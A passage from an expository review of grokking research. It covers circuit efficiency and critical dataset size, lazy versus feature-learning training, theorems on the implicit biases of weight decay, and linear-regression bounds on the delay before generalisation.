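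A rule gets every new example right, so its cost stays level. A memorising circuit gets almost every new example wrong and has to pay for each one. If $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ is the norm it needs to reach a certain logit on $D$ examples, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the norm the rule needs, the critical dataset size is the point where they meet:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

With only four or five examples, memorising is presumably more efficient than learning the rule. Well above the critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$, the rule is more efficient and the network should grok. Well below it, the network should go on memorising however long training lasts. On a very small task, memorising may remain more efficient even when the training set contains every possible example.

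The argument has the same form as the comparison of description lengths, in which a 500-bit rule became shorter than a lookup table at 74 training pairs. The team estimated that the crossover in weight norm comes much later, at somewhat below 1,500 pairs for transformers adding modulo 113. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links weight norm to description length for networks that apply their layers in a loop and store weights at a fixed precision. In such a network, a small norm means few non-zero weights, which a short list can describe. But the result concerns the smallest norm with which a network could perform the task, and ordinary training may end with a much larger one.

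The strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, should make no difference to the crossing. It multiplies both penalties, $\frac{\alpha}{2}P_{\text{mem}}^2$ and $\frac{\alpha}{2}P_{\text{gen}}^2$, so whichever is smaller at one strength is smaller at any other. But stronger decay also leads to smaller logits, so this holds only if two circuits with equal penalties at one logit size also have equal penalties at other sizes.

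### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113. They first predicted that memorising would become less efficient as the dataset grew, while the rule would stay equally efficient. To measure memorising alone, they trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. To measure the rule alone, they trained others on large datasets and kept those in which the cosine waves of the rotation method supplied more than 95% of the logits by size. They varied the amount of data and the weight decay in both groups. To produce the same logit, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm as the number of examples grew, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm.

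Memorising and generalising networks were less clearly separated than the theory suggests. Efficiency varied a lot between networks with different random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks beat the generalising ones. Random answers may also make memorising look less efficient than it is for real sums. A network can store 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 as one fact, but it has to store them separately if they have different random answers.

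The second prediction was ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it continues training on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples. Memorising is again the more efficient solution at that size, so training should shift weight back to it. The team trained networks on the whole table, then removed most of it and kept training on the rest. When the remaining set was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The transition was sharp, and ungrokking also appeared on many of nine further tasks.

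Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material destroys an old skill, but here the networks lost the rule without training on any new material. Every remaining example was correct and consistent with the rule. This is the most persuasive of the four results, since a theory in which grokking is late only because the rule is hard to find doesn't explain why a network would lose the rule after learning it.

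Third, the team predicted that the dataset size at which networks ungrok would not depend on the strength of weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided for addition and most of the other tasks.

The theory allows the fourth result, semi-grokking, but does not require it. Near $D_{\text{crit}}$ the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training might end with either of them or with a mixture. A mixture should produce a late rise to middling test accuracy. The team trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end, and in the paper's example, test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

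Semi-grokking may not be a stable end state. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have reached 100% test accuracy with more training. They suggest that a network may find several versions of the rule in turn, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. That would fit the theorem better than a lasting mixture, because each number in a transformer passes through several layers of weights, which suggests that $\kappa$ is above 2 and only one solution remains.

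The experiments also suggested that the critical dataset size is not a single number. Networks starting from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000, so efficiency alone does not determine the result. The networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss, which means the others had not found the best solution available. The paper's appendix accordingly describes $D_{\text{crit}}$ as "an oversimplified concept". A better description is a range of sizes in which the outcome depends on where training began.

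### Earlier versions of the idea

*Omnigrok* (2022) traces the starting point of this explanation to Rohin Shah, later a lead author of the circuit-efficiency paper. In 2021, Shah suggested that generalising solutions reach a lower loss than overfitting ones, which would lead training towards them.

Nanda and colleagues set out most of the argument, including the crossover between the two solutions, in an appendix to their study of the rotation method. They claimed that the generalising solution is simpler in the sense that it has smaller weights at the same training loss. The loss has to be fixed because any solution can have larger or smaller weights, depending on how confident its answers are. Circuit efficiency is essentially a measurable form of this claim.

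One of their experiments fits poorly with the later circuit-efficiency account, under which the strength of weight decay should affect the speed of the change but not its direction. With a modulus of 53 and about 840 training pairs, their networks generalised at a weight decay of 5 but never at 1. They took this to mean that such a small table is so easy to memorise that only strong weight decay makes the rule preferable. Perhaps the runs with weaker decay were too short.

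Davies and colleagues' model of fast and slow patterns had the same three ingredients, but it assumed a preference for the slow pattern by having it determine the answer wherever it applied. They also speculated that weight decay speeds up grokking by hindering memorisation. The 2023 theory replaces the assumed preference with a quantity that researchers can measure in separate networks.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found two competing parts inside a single network. Their task was sparse parity, in which each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions that the network has to learn. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, with weight decay. Before grokking, a large share of the neurons contributed to the answers. Afterwards, six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce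 the whole network's predictions in all five runs. The norm of those few neurons began to rise rapidly shortly before test accuracy jumped, while the norm of the rest slowly decayed.

This looks very much like weight moving from a circuit that needs more of it to one that needs less, and it shows that a falling total norm can hide strong growth in one part of the network. The sizes of six and eight neurons match two constructions for the product of three signs that the researchers worked out by hand. A network with four neurons can also compute this product, but training never produced one, so the competition evidently doesn't lead to the smallest solution.

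The paper also questions whether the first circuit only memorises. On modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was well above chance and matched the share of held-out sums that appeared in the training set in reverse order, such as 4 + 5 for 5 + 4. The networks had apparently learned that order doesn't matter long before they learned to add. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero. A "memorising circuit" may therefore contain some general knowledge, which would make a choice between pure memorisation and pure generalisation an idealisation.

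### Newer evidence on costs

Later measurements mostly support the claim that the rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a delay. The median ratio was 0.42, which corresponds to a cut of about 82% in the weight-decay penalty. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, with other settings fixed, the norm at the moment of grokking stayed nearly the same when the share of the table used for training changed. This should happen if the norm the rule needs doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

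The weight norm that the general rule needs is fixed only for a given task, though. In the same study, the norm at grokking rose from 42 for a modulus of 29 to 67 for a modulus of 97. When the rule needs a larger norm, it should take more training data before memorisation needs an even larger one. This may help explain why the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 16,000 pairs modulo 401 only memorised them, although fewer than 4,000 pairs were enough for generalisation modulo 113.

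The strength of weight decay strongly affects whether a network groks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), no network grokked within 15,000 steps at a strength of 0.01 or less. All did between 0.1 and 1, three of ten did at 2, and none did at 5. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, saw the same pattern in a transformer with about 12,000 parameters. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero.

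The failures under weak decay are consistent with a fixed critical size, because weak decay slows the change and the runs had a time limit. When decay is very strong, the penalty on the weights needed for large logits may outweigh their benefit for any circuit. The original test avoided both problems by starting from networks that had already learned the rule. It therefore supports the narrower claim that, within a moderate range, the strength of decay doesn't affect which solution a network keeps.

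### What sets the critical size?

Several groups have confirmed that some threshold exists. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that small transformers trained on less than a certain amount of data memorised modular addition but did not generalise. Above that amount, the steps needed to generalise dropped from 3,500 to 500, while the steps needed to memorise hardly changed.

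*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the threshold depends on the size of the network. Transformers with a width of 64 needed about 3,000 pairs modulo 113 to reach near-perfect test accuracy, and transformers half as wide needed about 4,000. Semi-grokking covered a range of roughly 1,000 pairs at every width. These figures are averages over 11 random starts, so some of the intermediate results could come from averaging successful runs with failed ones. The efficiency argument doesn't predict the effect of width, because it has no formula for how efficient either circuit is in a particular network.

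At a width of 8, the networks were too small to memorise 3,000 pairs. Some memorised part of the data, then learned the rule and improved on training and test examples together while their weight norm rose. These networks needed the rule to fit the training set, whereas efficiency matters only when a network has room for both solutions.

For some tasks, how far generalisation lags behind memorisation may depend on the mix of training data rather than the amount. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them, just as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the birth year of Barack's wife. Adding more data with the same ratio of conclusions to basic facts did not change the lag, but raising the ratio shortened it.

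The result can be explained by counting what each circuit has to store. With $N$ basic facts and $\phi N$ conclusions, a memorising circuit stores $(1+\phi)N$ items. A generalising circuit looks up one fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or $2N$ items. The memorising circuit therefore stores at least $(1+\phi)/2$ times as many items, which is about 4 times for $\phi = 7.2$ and 9.5 times for $\phi = 18$. This ratio doesn't depend on $N$. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The correction keeps the efficiency argument but drops the assumption that a rule takes the same amount of storage however much data there is. That assumption holds for modular addition, where extra examples add nothing to what the rule has to store, but here both circuits have to store each new basic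 fact.

### A challenge from distillation

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report generalisation below the critical size. They trained a transformer to add modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second transformer adding modulo 107, which learned partly from the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the table, the second network generalised quickly. Without a teacher, networks did not generalise in 30,000 steps. The teacher helped even without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential for grokking.

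This is a weaker objection to the critical dataset size than it sounds. Twenty per cent of the table is about 2,290 pairs, which is more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their semi-grokking runs. Some of those runs generalised only after millions of epochs, so the networks without a teacher may have needed more time rather than more data. The teacher's probabilities also give the second network information that the bare answers lack, which changes what it has to fit. The rising norm is a more serious difficulty, since the theory is that training moves to the rule because doing so lowers the norm.

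The new solution may be simpler by a measure other than the weight norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that a small penalty favouring another property, such as few nonzero weights or a low-rank matrix, can also cause grokking if a solution with that property fits the data. The ordinary weight norm can grow in the process. However, the penalty has to suit the task. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty that encourages most weights to be zero, their networks did not grok, possibly because the rotation method uses many neurons.

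Grokking can happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues regard as the biggest gap in their theory. They suspect that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards efficient circuits, and that this bias adds to the effect of weight decay and can replace it.

### The race between the circuits

Efficiency explains why a network would end up with the rule, but generalisation is delayed only if the network memorises first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests this on modular division. It measured how long transformers of each size took to memorise random answers and to generalise on real division. Small networks memorised so slowly that they learned the rule first and showed no delay, even when they could store the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster and grokked.

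The network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten moduli. However, grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The measurement could explain part of this gap, because a network learning real division may be memorising at the same time, and the two processes could interfere.

The match supports the third row of the simulation, where equal speeds removed the delay, but it doesn't explain the speeds themselves. The open puzzles that Varma and colleagues list include the slow development of generalising circuits, the influence of the random initialisation, and the steep rise in grokking time as data gets scarce. Their theory also assumes that there are no intermediate circuits between the two kinds. If a network could improve through a series of partial rules, each a little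 more efficient than the last, test accuracy would climb in small steps from early on. The many plateaus in the semi-grokking runs suggest that some intermediate circuits exist, at least near the critical size.

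## Why is the memorising solution found first?

A popular explanation for why memorisation comes first is that a large network can fit its training examples while its internal features stay almost as random as they were at the start. Features that suit the task take longer to develop, and on this view a network groks when it develops them late.

### Fitting data with random features

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a feature, some property of the input. The readout, the last layer of weights, adds up the features to produce the scores. If the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the readout, fitting the data means solving linear equations, one for each training example. If there are at least as many independent features as examples, these equations have a solution for any set of answers, even random ones.

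A network can behave in much the same way when training is free to change every layer. As long as the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the output is nearly linear in how far they have moved:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(w_0,x)$ measures how strongly the output for input $x$ responds to each weight. In the lazy regime, these responses stay approximately fixed during training, so they act as fixed features and training only decides how much of each to use. In feature learning, which many papers call the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the responses.

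Large starting weights make a network lazy, meaning that its output's sensitivity to each weight hardly changes during training. For example, a model might have two weights, $u$ and $v$, and an output, $u^2 - v^2$, that has to reach 1. If both weights start at 10, gradient descent moves them to about 10.025 and 9.975, a change of 0.25%. If both start at 0.1, $u$ grows tenfold to 1.0 and $v$ shrinks to 0.01. The output's derivative with respect to $u$ is $2u$, so it hardly changes in the first case and grows tenfold in the second. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the scale of the readout and the learning rate as other factors that help determine whether training is lazy.

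A lazy network's prediction for a new example depends on which training examples resemble it. The neural tangent kernel measures this resemblance as $\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x')$, which is large when the same weights influence the outputs for both inputs. A kernel solution is a fit that relies on these fixed resemblances.

In modular addition, inputs that look similar to an untrained network usually have different answers. If a wide network with random weights receives the two numbers as separate symbols, its features for 5 + 4 are more like those for 5 + 3, which shares a number, than those for 6 + 3, which has the same answer. Two different pairs with the same sum never have the same number in the same position, so pairs with the same answer are always among the least alike. Handwritten digits are easier in this respect because two images of a 7 usually have many dark pixels in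 common.

### Turning laziness up and down

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that grokking occurs when a network starts in the lazy regime with features that suit the task badly, and learns better ones only after its training loss is low. The dataset must also have enough examples for the network to learn good features, but too few for it to generalise with the initial ones.

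They tested this on a network simple enough to analyse by hand. It has $N$ neurons and has to learn a target $y$ that depends on only one direction, $\beta$, in the input:

$$f(w,x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2, \qquad y(x) = \frac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ multiplies the network's output and is unrelated to the weight decay $\alpha$ above. A higher $\alpha$ makes the network lazier, because a smaller change in the weights produces the same change in the output. The setting $\epsilon$ controls how strongly the neurons respond to squares. Since the target is a square, a small $\epsilon$ gives the network poor initial features.

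Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and lowering it shortened the delay until grokking disappeared. The team divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the early training speed the same, so the longer delays weren't simply the result of slower training. At very high values of $\alpha$, the network stayed close to its initial features and its final test loss was poor.

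A small $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. A network with better initial features can greatly reduce its training loss without changing them, whereas one with poor features has to learn new ones.

The condition on dataset size follows from how much data each kind of training needs. For inputs made of $D$ numbers, the number of examples needed to learn this target is proportional to $D^2$ for a lazy network and to $D$ for a network that learns features. If $D$ is 100, that means roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. In the experiments, networks trained on 50 examples never generalised, those trained on 120 grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

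The network's formula shows that its initial features respond much more strongly to linear patterns than to squares. Training therefore first fits the data with a linear function, which is useless for predicting the target, so test loss rises. From about epoch 1,000 to 2,000, the neurons' weights turn towards $\beta$, the linear part shrinks and test loss falls.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the task. They ranked patterns of answers by how strongly the initial kernel favoured them, and used some of them as training labels. On the highest-ranked pattern, training and test loss fell together. On the 70th, the network grokked, and on the 100th, it never generalised with the data available.

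Raising $\alpha$ also lengthened the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, and at $\alpha = 0.15$ there was no grokking. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed a long delay, and then raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay ends the lazy regime because it shrinks every weight regardless of its role, which soon changes the features.

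These experiments show that $\alpha$ controls the delay, but the evidence that the transformer is strictly lazy is weaker. When the team compared the transformer with its linear approximation, the two soon diverged, although the transformer still grokked. They conclude that leaving the lazy regime is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. In a network trained with weight decay, $\alpha$ also affects how large the weights must be for the network to give confident answers, so changing $\alpha$ changes more than laziness.

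### From the nearest fit to the smallest

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved that a network with large starting weights and small weight decay first reaches a kernel solution and only later one with small weights. The theorem applies to smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, for some fixed $L$. It also requires the output to be zero at the start of training.

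Let the starting weights be $s\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is fixed and $s$ sets their scale. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of weight decay, and suppose $\lambda$ shrinks as a fixed negative power of $s$. For training with squared error and any $c$ between 0 and 1, two results hold as $s$ grows without limit.

At time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\ln s$, the network computes the kernel solution:

$$f(\theta;x) \to \nabla f(\bar\theta;x)\cdot h^*, \quad \text{where } h^* \text{ minimises } \|h\| \text{ subject to } \nabla f(\bar\theta;x_i)\cdot h = y_i \text{ for all } i$$

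At some time between $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln s$ and $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\ln s$, the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(\theta;x_i) = y_i \text{ for all } i$$

Training first finds the fit that requires the smallest change from the (rescaled) starting weights, and then moves to a fit with small weights. The switch is brief compared with the wait before it, because $c$ can be as close to zero as we like. A matching result holds for classification, where the late solution has the largest margin for its weight norm. The margin is the lead of the correct answer on the training example where that lead is smallest.

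Generalisation is delayed because weight decay shrinks all the starting weights in proportion, which leaves their direction, and therefore the features, almost unchanged. Fitting the data requires large relative changes only once the weights have shrunk to an ordinary size, as in the model that started at 0.1.

One of the paper's examples is the multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96, with every entry divided by $97^2$. The model represents the table as $UU^\top - VV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are square matrices that both start as the same multiple of the identity matrix, and it trains on a random 5% of the entries. In the lazy regime, each entry shares weights only with its mirror image across the diagonal, so correcting one entry changes only those two. The theorem implies that training fits every entry the model has seen and sets all the others to zero, apart from mirror images of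 the training entries. This solution is a lookup table, and gradient descent reaches it because the starting features connect each entry only to its mirror image.

The later solution relies on a pattern in the multiplication table: every row is a multiple of the same row. The table therefore has rank 1, and for this model a small weight norm favours low rank. In the experiment, training loss fell within about 10 steps, while test loss dropped only after about a million.

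As with the three-weight model in the previous section, moving to a smaller norm helps only if it suits the true rule. Suppose a model of the same form builds each weight $w_i$ as $u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and its one training example is (2, 1, 1) with the answer 2. If all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same large value, the nearest fit is (0.67, 0.33, 0.33). Each $w_i$ needs $u_i$ and $v_i$ with a squared norm of at least $|w_i|$, so this fit needs a total of at least 1.33, while (1, 0, 0) fits equally well and needs only 1. Weight decay therefore concentrates the weights on one input here, whereas it spread them evenly in the earlier model, which used its weights directly. The move corrects the model if the true rule is to copy the first number, but ruins it if the true rule uses all three numbers in the proportions of the first fit.

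Lyu and colleagues trained a network on a two-class classification task. It reached 100% test accuracy, but after much more training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this harmful version of grokking "misgrokking".

The theorem proves that this mechanism can cause grokking, but not that it did so in the transformers of the original experiments. It applies in the limit of ever larger starting weights and excludes networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero. The paper's own modular addition network has such neurons, and it grokked with starting weights of standard size. Making those weights up to 100 times larger only delayed the rise in test accuracy.

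### Inflated weights on images, text and molecules

*Omnigrok* had already linked grokking to large starting weights, but explained it by the weight norm itself. *Omnigrok* trained a network at each of many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, and recorded the final losses. Plotted against the norm, training loss was L-shaped, high for very small norms and close to zero beyond a certain size. Test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm.

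A network that starts to the right of the U's lowest point can fit its training data at a nearby weight norm, where test loss is high. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm until the network generalises. The paper argues that grokking is rare because standard starting weights are too small for this to happen. To test this, the team enlarged the starting weights of networks trained on three kinds of ordinary data and shrank the training sets.

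| Task | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 | enlarged | fits quickly; test accuracy rises much later |
| Judging film reviews positive or negative (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times standard | fits within 100 steps; starts to generalise around step 1,000, without a sharp jump |
| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 times standard | test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

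With standard starting weights, none of the three showed grokking. Large training sets also prevented it for reviews and molecules, because test loss then had much the same shape as training loss.

These results show that grokking isn't restricted to arithmetic, but there are good reasons to doubt that the norm itself matters. Lyu and colleagues point out that in many common networks the norm doesn't limit which answers are possible. For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer network without offsets multiplies all the scores by four but changes none of the answers. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on handwritten digits by lowering the output scale $\alpha$ to 0.0001, without changing the enlarged starting weights. They also found that in a two-layer network, the final test loss depended on $\alpha$ times the square of the initial weight scale, so changing the output scale could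 have the same effect as changing the weight scale. This suggests that large starting weights delay generalisation by making the network lazy.

Researchers still disagree about whether a falling weight norm leads to generalisation or follows from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) contrasts *Omnigrok*, in which a falling norm allows the network to generalise, with the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which the network must find an efficient circuit before its norm can fall without harming accuracy.

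*Two Speeds of Learning* raises a more serious doubt about the digit experiment. It repeats the experiment and reports a final test accuracy of only about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a much older method. It also fits a new readout to the network's current features at intervals during training. The accuracy of this readout falls during the plateau, so training is making the features worse. With standard starting weights and 10,000 images, the damage and the delay disappear. The late rise on digits may therefore be a partial recovery from a bad start, which would make it a poor model for arithmetic, where networks end up almost perfect.

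*Omnigrok* gives a separate explanation for why arithmetic groks with standard starting weights. If the embeddings of the numbers are random, the rest of the network has to handle about $p^2$ unrelated pairs, or 12,769 for $p = 113$. If they are orderly, it has to distinguish only about $p$ sums. Memorising with random embeddings therefore takes large weights, even if the network starts with small ones. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorisation, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. Fixing the norm at 0.8 times the standard starting value almost eliminated the delay. For digits, generalisation depends much less on learning a better representation, because the raw pixels are already a good one.

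### Slow embeddings and fast decoders

Several of the same researchers had earlier explained grokking by how quickly embeddings become orderly. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a small network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder that produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both and answers 5 + 9 correctly without having been trained on it.

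When two training sums have the same answer, a decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can fit both only if the embeddings in each sum add up to the same point. Each such pair gives an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the only solutions left place the numbers at equal intervals along a line. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this would happen once training included about 40% of the 55 distinct sums, and trained networks showed a threshold at the same fraction.

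That explains why a network can generalise, but the delay depends on how fast each part of the network learns. The team varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the outcomes into four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
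| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings learned slowly, the model memorised, because the decoder could fit the embeddings while they were still disordered. Grokking lay between memorisation and comprehension in the maps of settings, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it results from badly tuned settings. For example, in a transformer adding modulo 53, heavy dropout in the decoder brought generalisation forward to before step 1,000 and removed the delay.

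The phases describe learning curves, so one phase can include networks in quite different states. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) separates networks that are stuck in the lazy regime from those that have learned features which don't generalise, for instance because the data is scarce or noisy. Both kinds would count as memorisation in the table, but more training could help only those in the lazy regime. As Lyu and colleagues object, the equations of Liu and colleagues also leave part of the delay unexplained, because they describe how the embeddings become orderly but not why the network overfits before that.

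*Two Speeds of Learning* measured the features and the readout separately in networks trained on modular addition, on combining reorderings of five objects and on sparse parity. It judged the features by their critical dimension, roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which one can project the features and still separate the classes with flat boundaries. A lower number means better-organised features. If the features stayed fixed until grokking began, this number would stay level and then drop.

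Instead, it fell gradually. Between 20% and 80% of the total fall on training examples, and between 5% and 50% on test examples, came before test accuracy started to rise. This rules out the strict version of the lazy account, in which features don't change at all during the plateau. But the lower end of the range for test examples is close to what that account predicts, so some of the networks may be nearly lazy.

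Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples much better than the test examples. This imbalance was usually largest after the network had fitted its training set and before test accuracy began to rise, and then it faded. It was much smaller in networks that generalised without a delay, but most of those networks also had more training data and different settings, so the comparison can't show that the imbalance causes the delay.

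The evidence therefore suggests that the network learns the memorising solution faster than the general one, rather than switching between two regimes. This also fits the gradual growth of the rotation circuit in Nanda's networks, and Kumar and colleagues' observation that a linear approximation soon stopped describing their transformer well.

### Late features or late simplicity?

Late feature learning mostly describes how a network reaches a simpler solution, so it is compatible with the simplification proposal. In the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, the two happen together. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the lazy regime ends, and the network then learns features that let it fit the same data with a small norm.

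The network that Kumar and colleagues analysed is a harder case, because it had no weight decay and its norm rose. By another measure, it still became much simpler. Its weights can be summarised by the matrix $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$, which records the directions in which the neurons' weights point. At the start, $M$ is close to the identity matrix, so all $D$ directions are equally represented. A network with no test error needs

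$$M = \frac{1}{\alpha\epsilon}\,\beta\beta^\top$$

which has rank 1, along with weights that average to zero across the neurons. Learning the right feature here means replacing $D$ directions with one.

Kumar and colleagues accept Varma's claim that there are two kinds of solution and that the memorising one dominates early, but reject the claim that training leaves it because the other has a smaller norm. In their network, the initial features fit the training data imperfectly, so some training loss remains and continues to change the features. The final solution has low rank because the target depends on a single direction, so explaining it doesn't require a preference for simple solutions. Misgrokking is evidence that such a preference can also act on its own, since weight decay moved the misgrokking network to a solution that had a smaller norm but was wrong.

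The kernel solution is also simple in one sense, because it requires the smallest change from the random starting weights. Cullen and colleagues' formula for memorisation describes this lazy stage, and it gave a lower value than their formula for the generalising solution. Whether grokking is a simplification therefore depends on whether a solution is measured by its distance from the starting weights or by the size of its own weights.

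Feature learning and simplification can also come at different times. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, the effective dimension of the embeddings, averaged over 100 random starts, rose until the network generalised, then fell sharply. By that measure, the network was still becoming more complex while it learned the features it needed to generalise.

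## What determines the length of the delay?

The delay depends on how fast a network fits its training examples and how fast it gets rid of whatever makes it wrong on new ones. We can calculate both speeds in linear regression. A linear model is the extreme case of a lazy network because its features never change, but it can generalise long after it has fitted its training set.

### Linear regression with more weights than examples

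Suppose a model predicts $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists $m$ fixed features of the input $x$, and $\theta$ is a list of $m$ weights. There are only $n$ training examples, fewer than $m$, and their answers $y_i$ come from some true weights $\theta^*$. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weight norm. With gradient descent, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\phi(x_i)$$

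Every correction in the sum is a multiple of some training example's features. The data can therefore change the weights only in directions that combine those $n$ feature lists. We can split the weights into a constrained part, which lies in these directions, and a free part, which is perpendicular to all of them and doesn't affect any training answer.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one training example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Weights of (5, −3) fit it perfectly. They are the sum of a constrained part, (1, 1), and a free part, (4, −4), which cancels out on the training example. If the true rule is to add the two numbers, the answer for (1, 0) should be 1, but the model gives 5. Only weight decay pushes the free part towards zero, because the free part doesn't affect the training error. This leaves the model with the correct weights of (1, 1).

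The free part shrinks by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. The error in the constrained part shrinks by a fraction of at least $\eta(\mu+\lambda)$ per step, where $\mu$ measures how much the training examples vary in the constrained direction where they vary least. If these rates are 0.0001 and 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps for the free part and about 44 for the constrained part. The training error is then tiny almost from the start, while the test error stays high for tens of thousands of steps.

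Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this argument into a proof that covers all three stages: early fitting, a long period of poor generalisation, and eventual success. Let $t_{\text{fit}}$ be the last step at which the training loss is at least $\varepsilon$, and $t_{\text{gen}}$ the first at which the test loss is at most $c$. If the starting weights are random with variance $\nu^2$, then under conditions on $n$, $m$ and $\lambda$, with high probability,

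$$t_{\text{fit}} \le \frac{1}{2\eta\mu}\ln\frac{6b^2\|\theta_0\|^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad t_{\text{gen}} \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\big(\sqrt{c/s}+\|\theta^*\|\big)^2}$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the starting weights, $b$ is the greatest possible length of a feature list, and $s$ measures how much new examples vary in the direction where they vary least. Weight decay appears only in the second bound, which doubles when weight decay is halved. The size of the starting weights matters much less because it appears inside logarithms.

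The main experiment used 100 examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Here, a sharper version of the bounds implies that the model fits the training data before about step 1,500 and generalises after about step 12,000. Solving the equations directly gives about step 23,000 for generalisation, roughly twice the bound. Measured times varied with each setting as predicted, and two-layer networks with both layers trained showed similar trends.

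Once the free part is gone, the model is close to the smallest-norm solution that fits the data. This solution matches $\theta^*$ in the constrained directions and is zero in the others, so its error comes from the free part of $\theta^*$. It generalises if that part has little effect on new examples.

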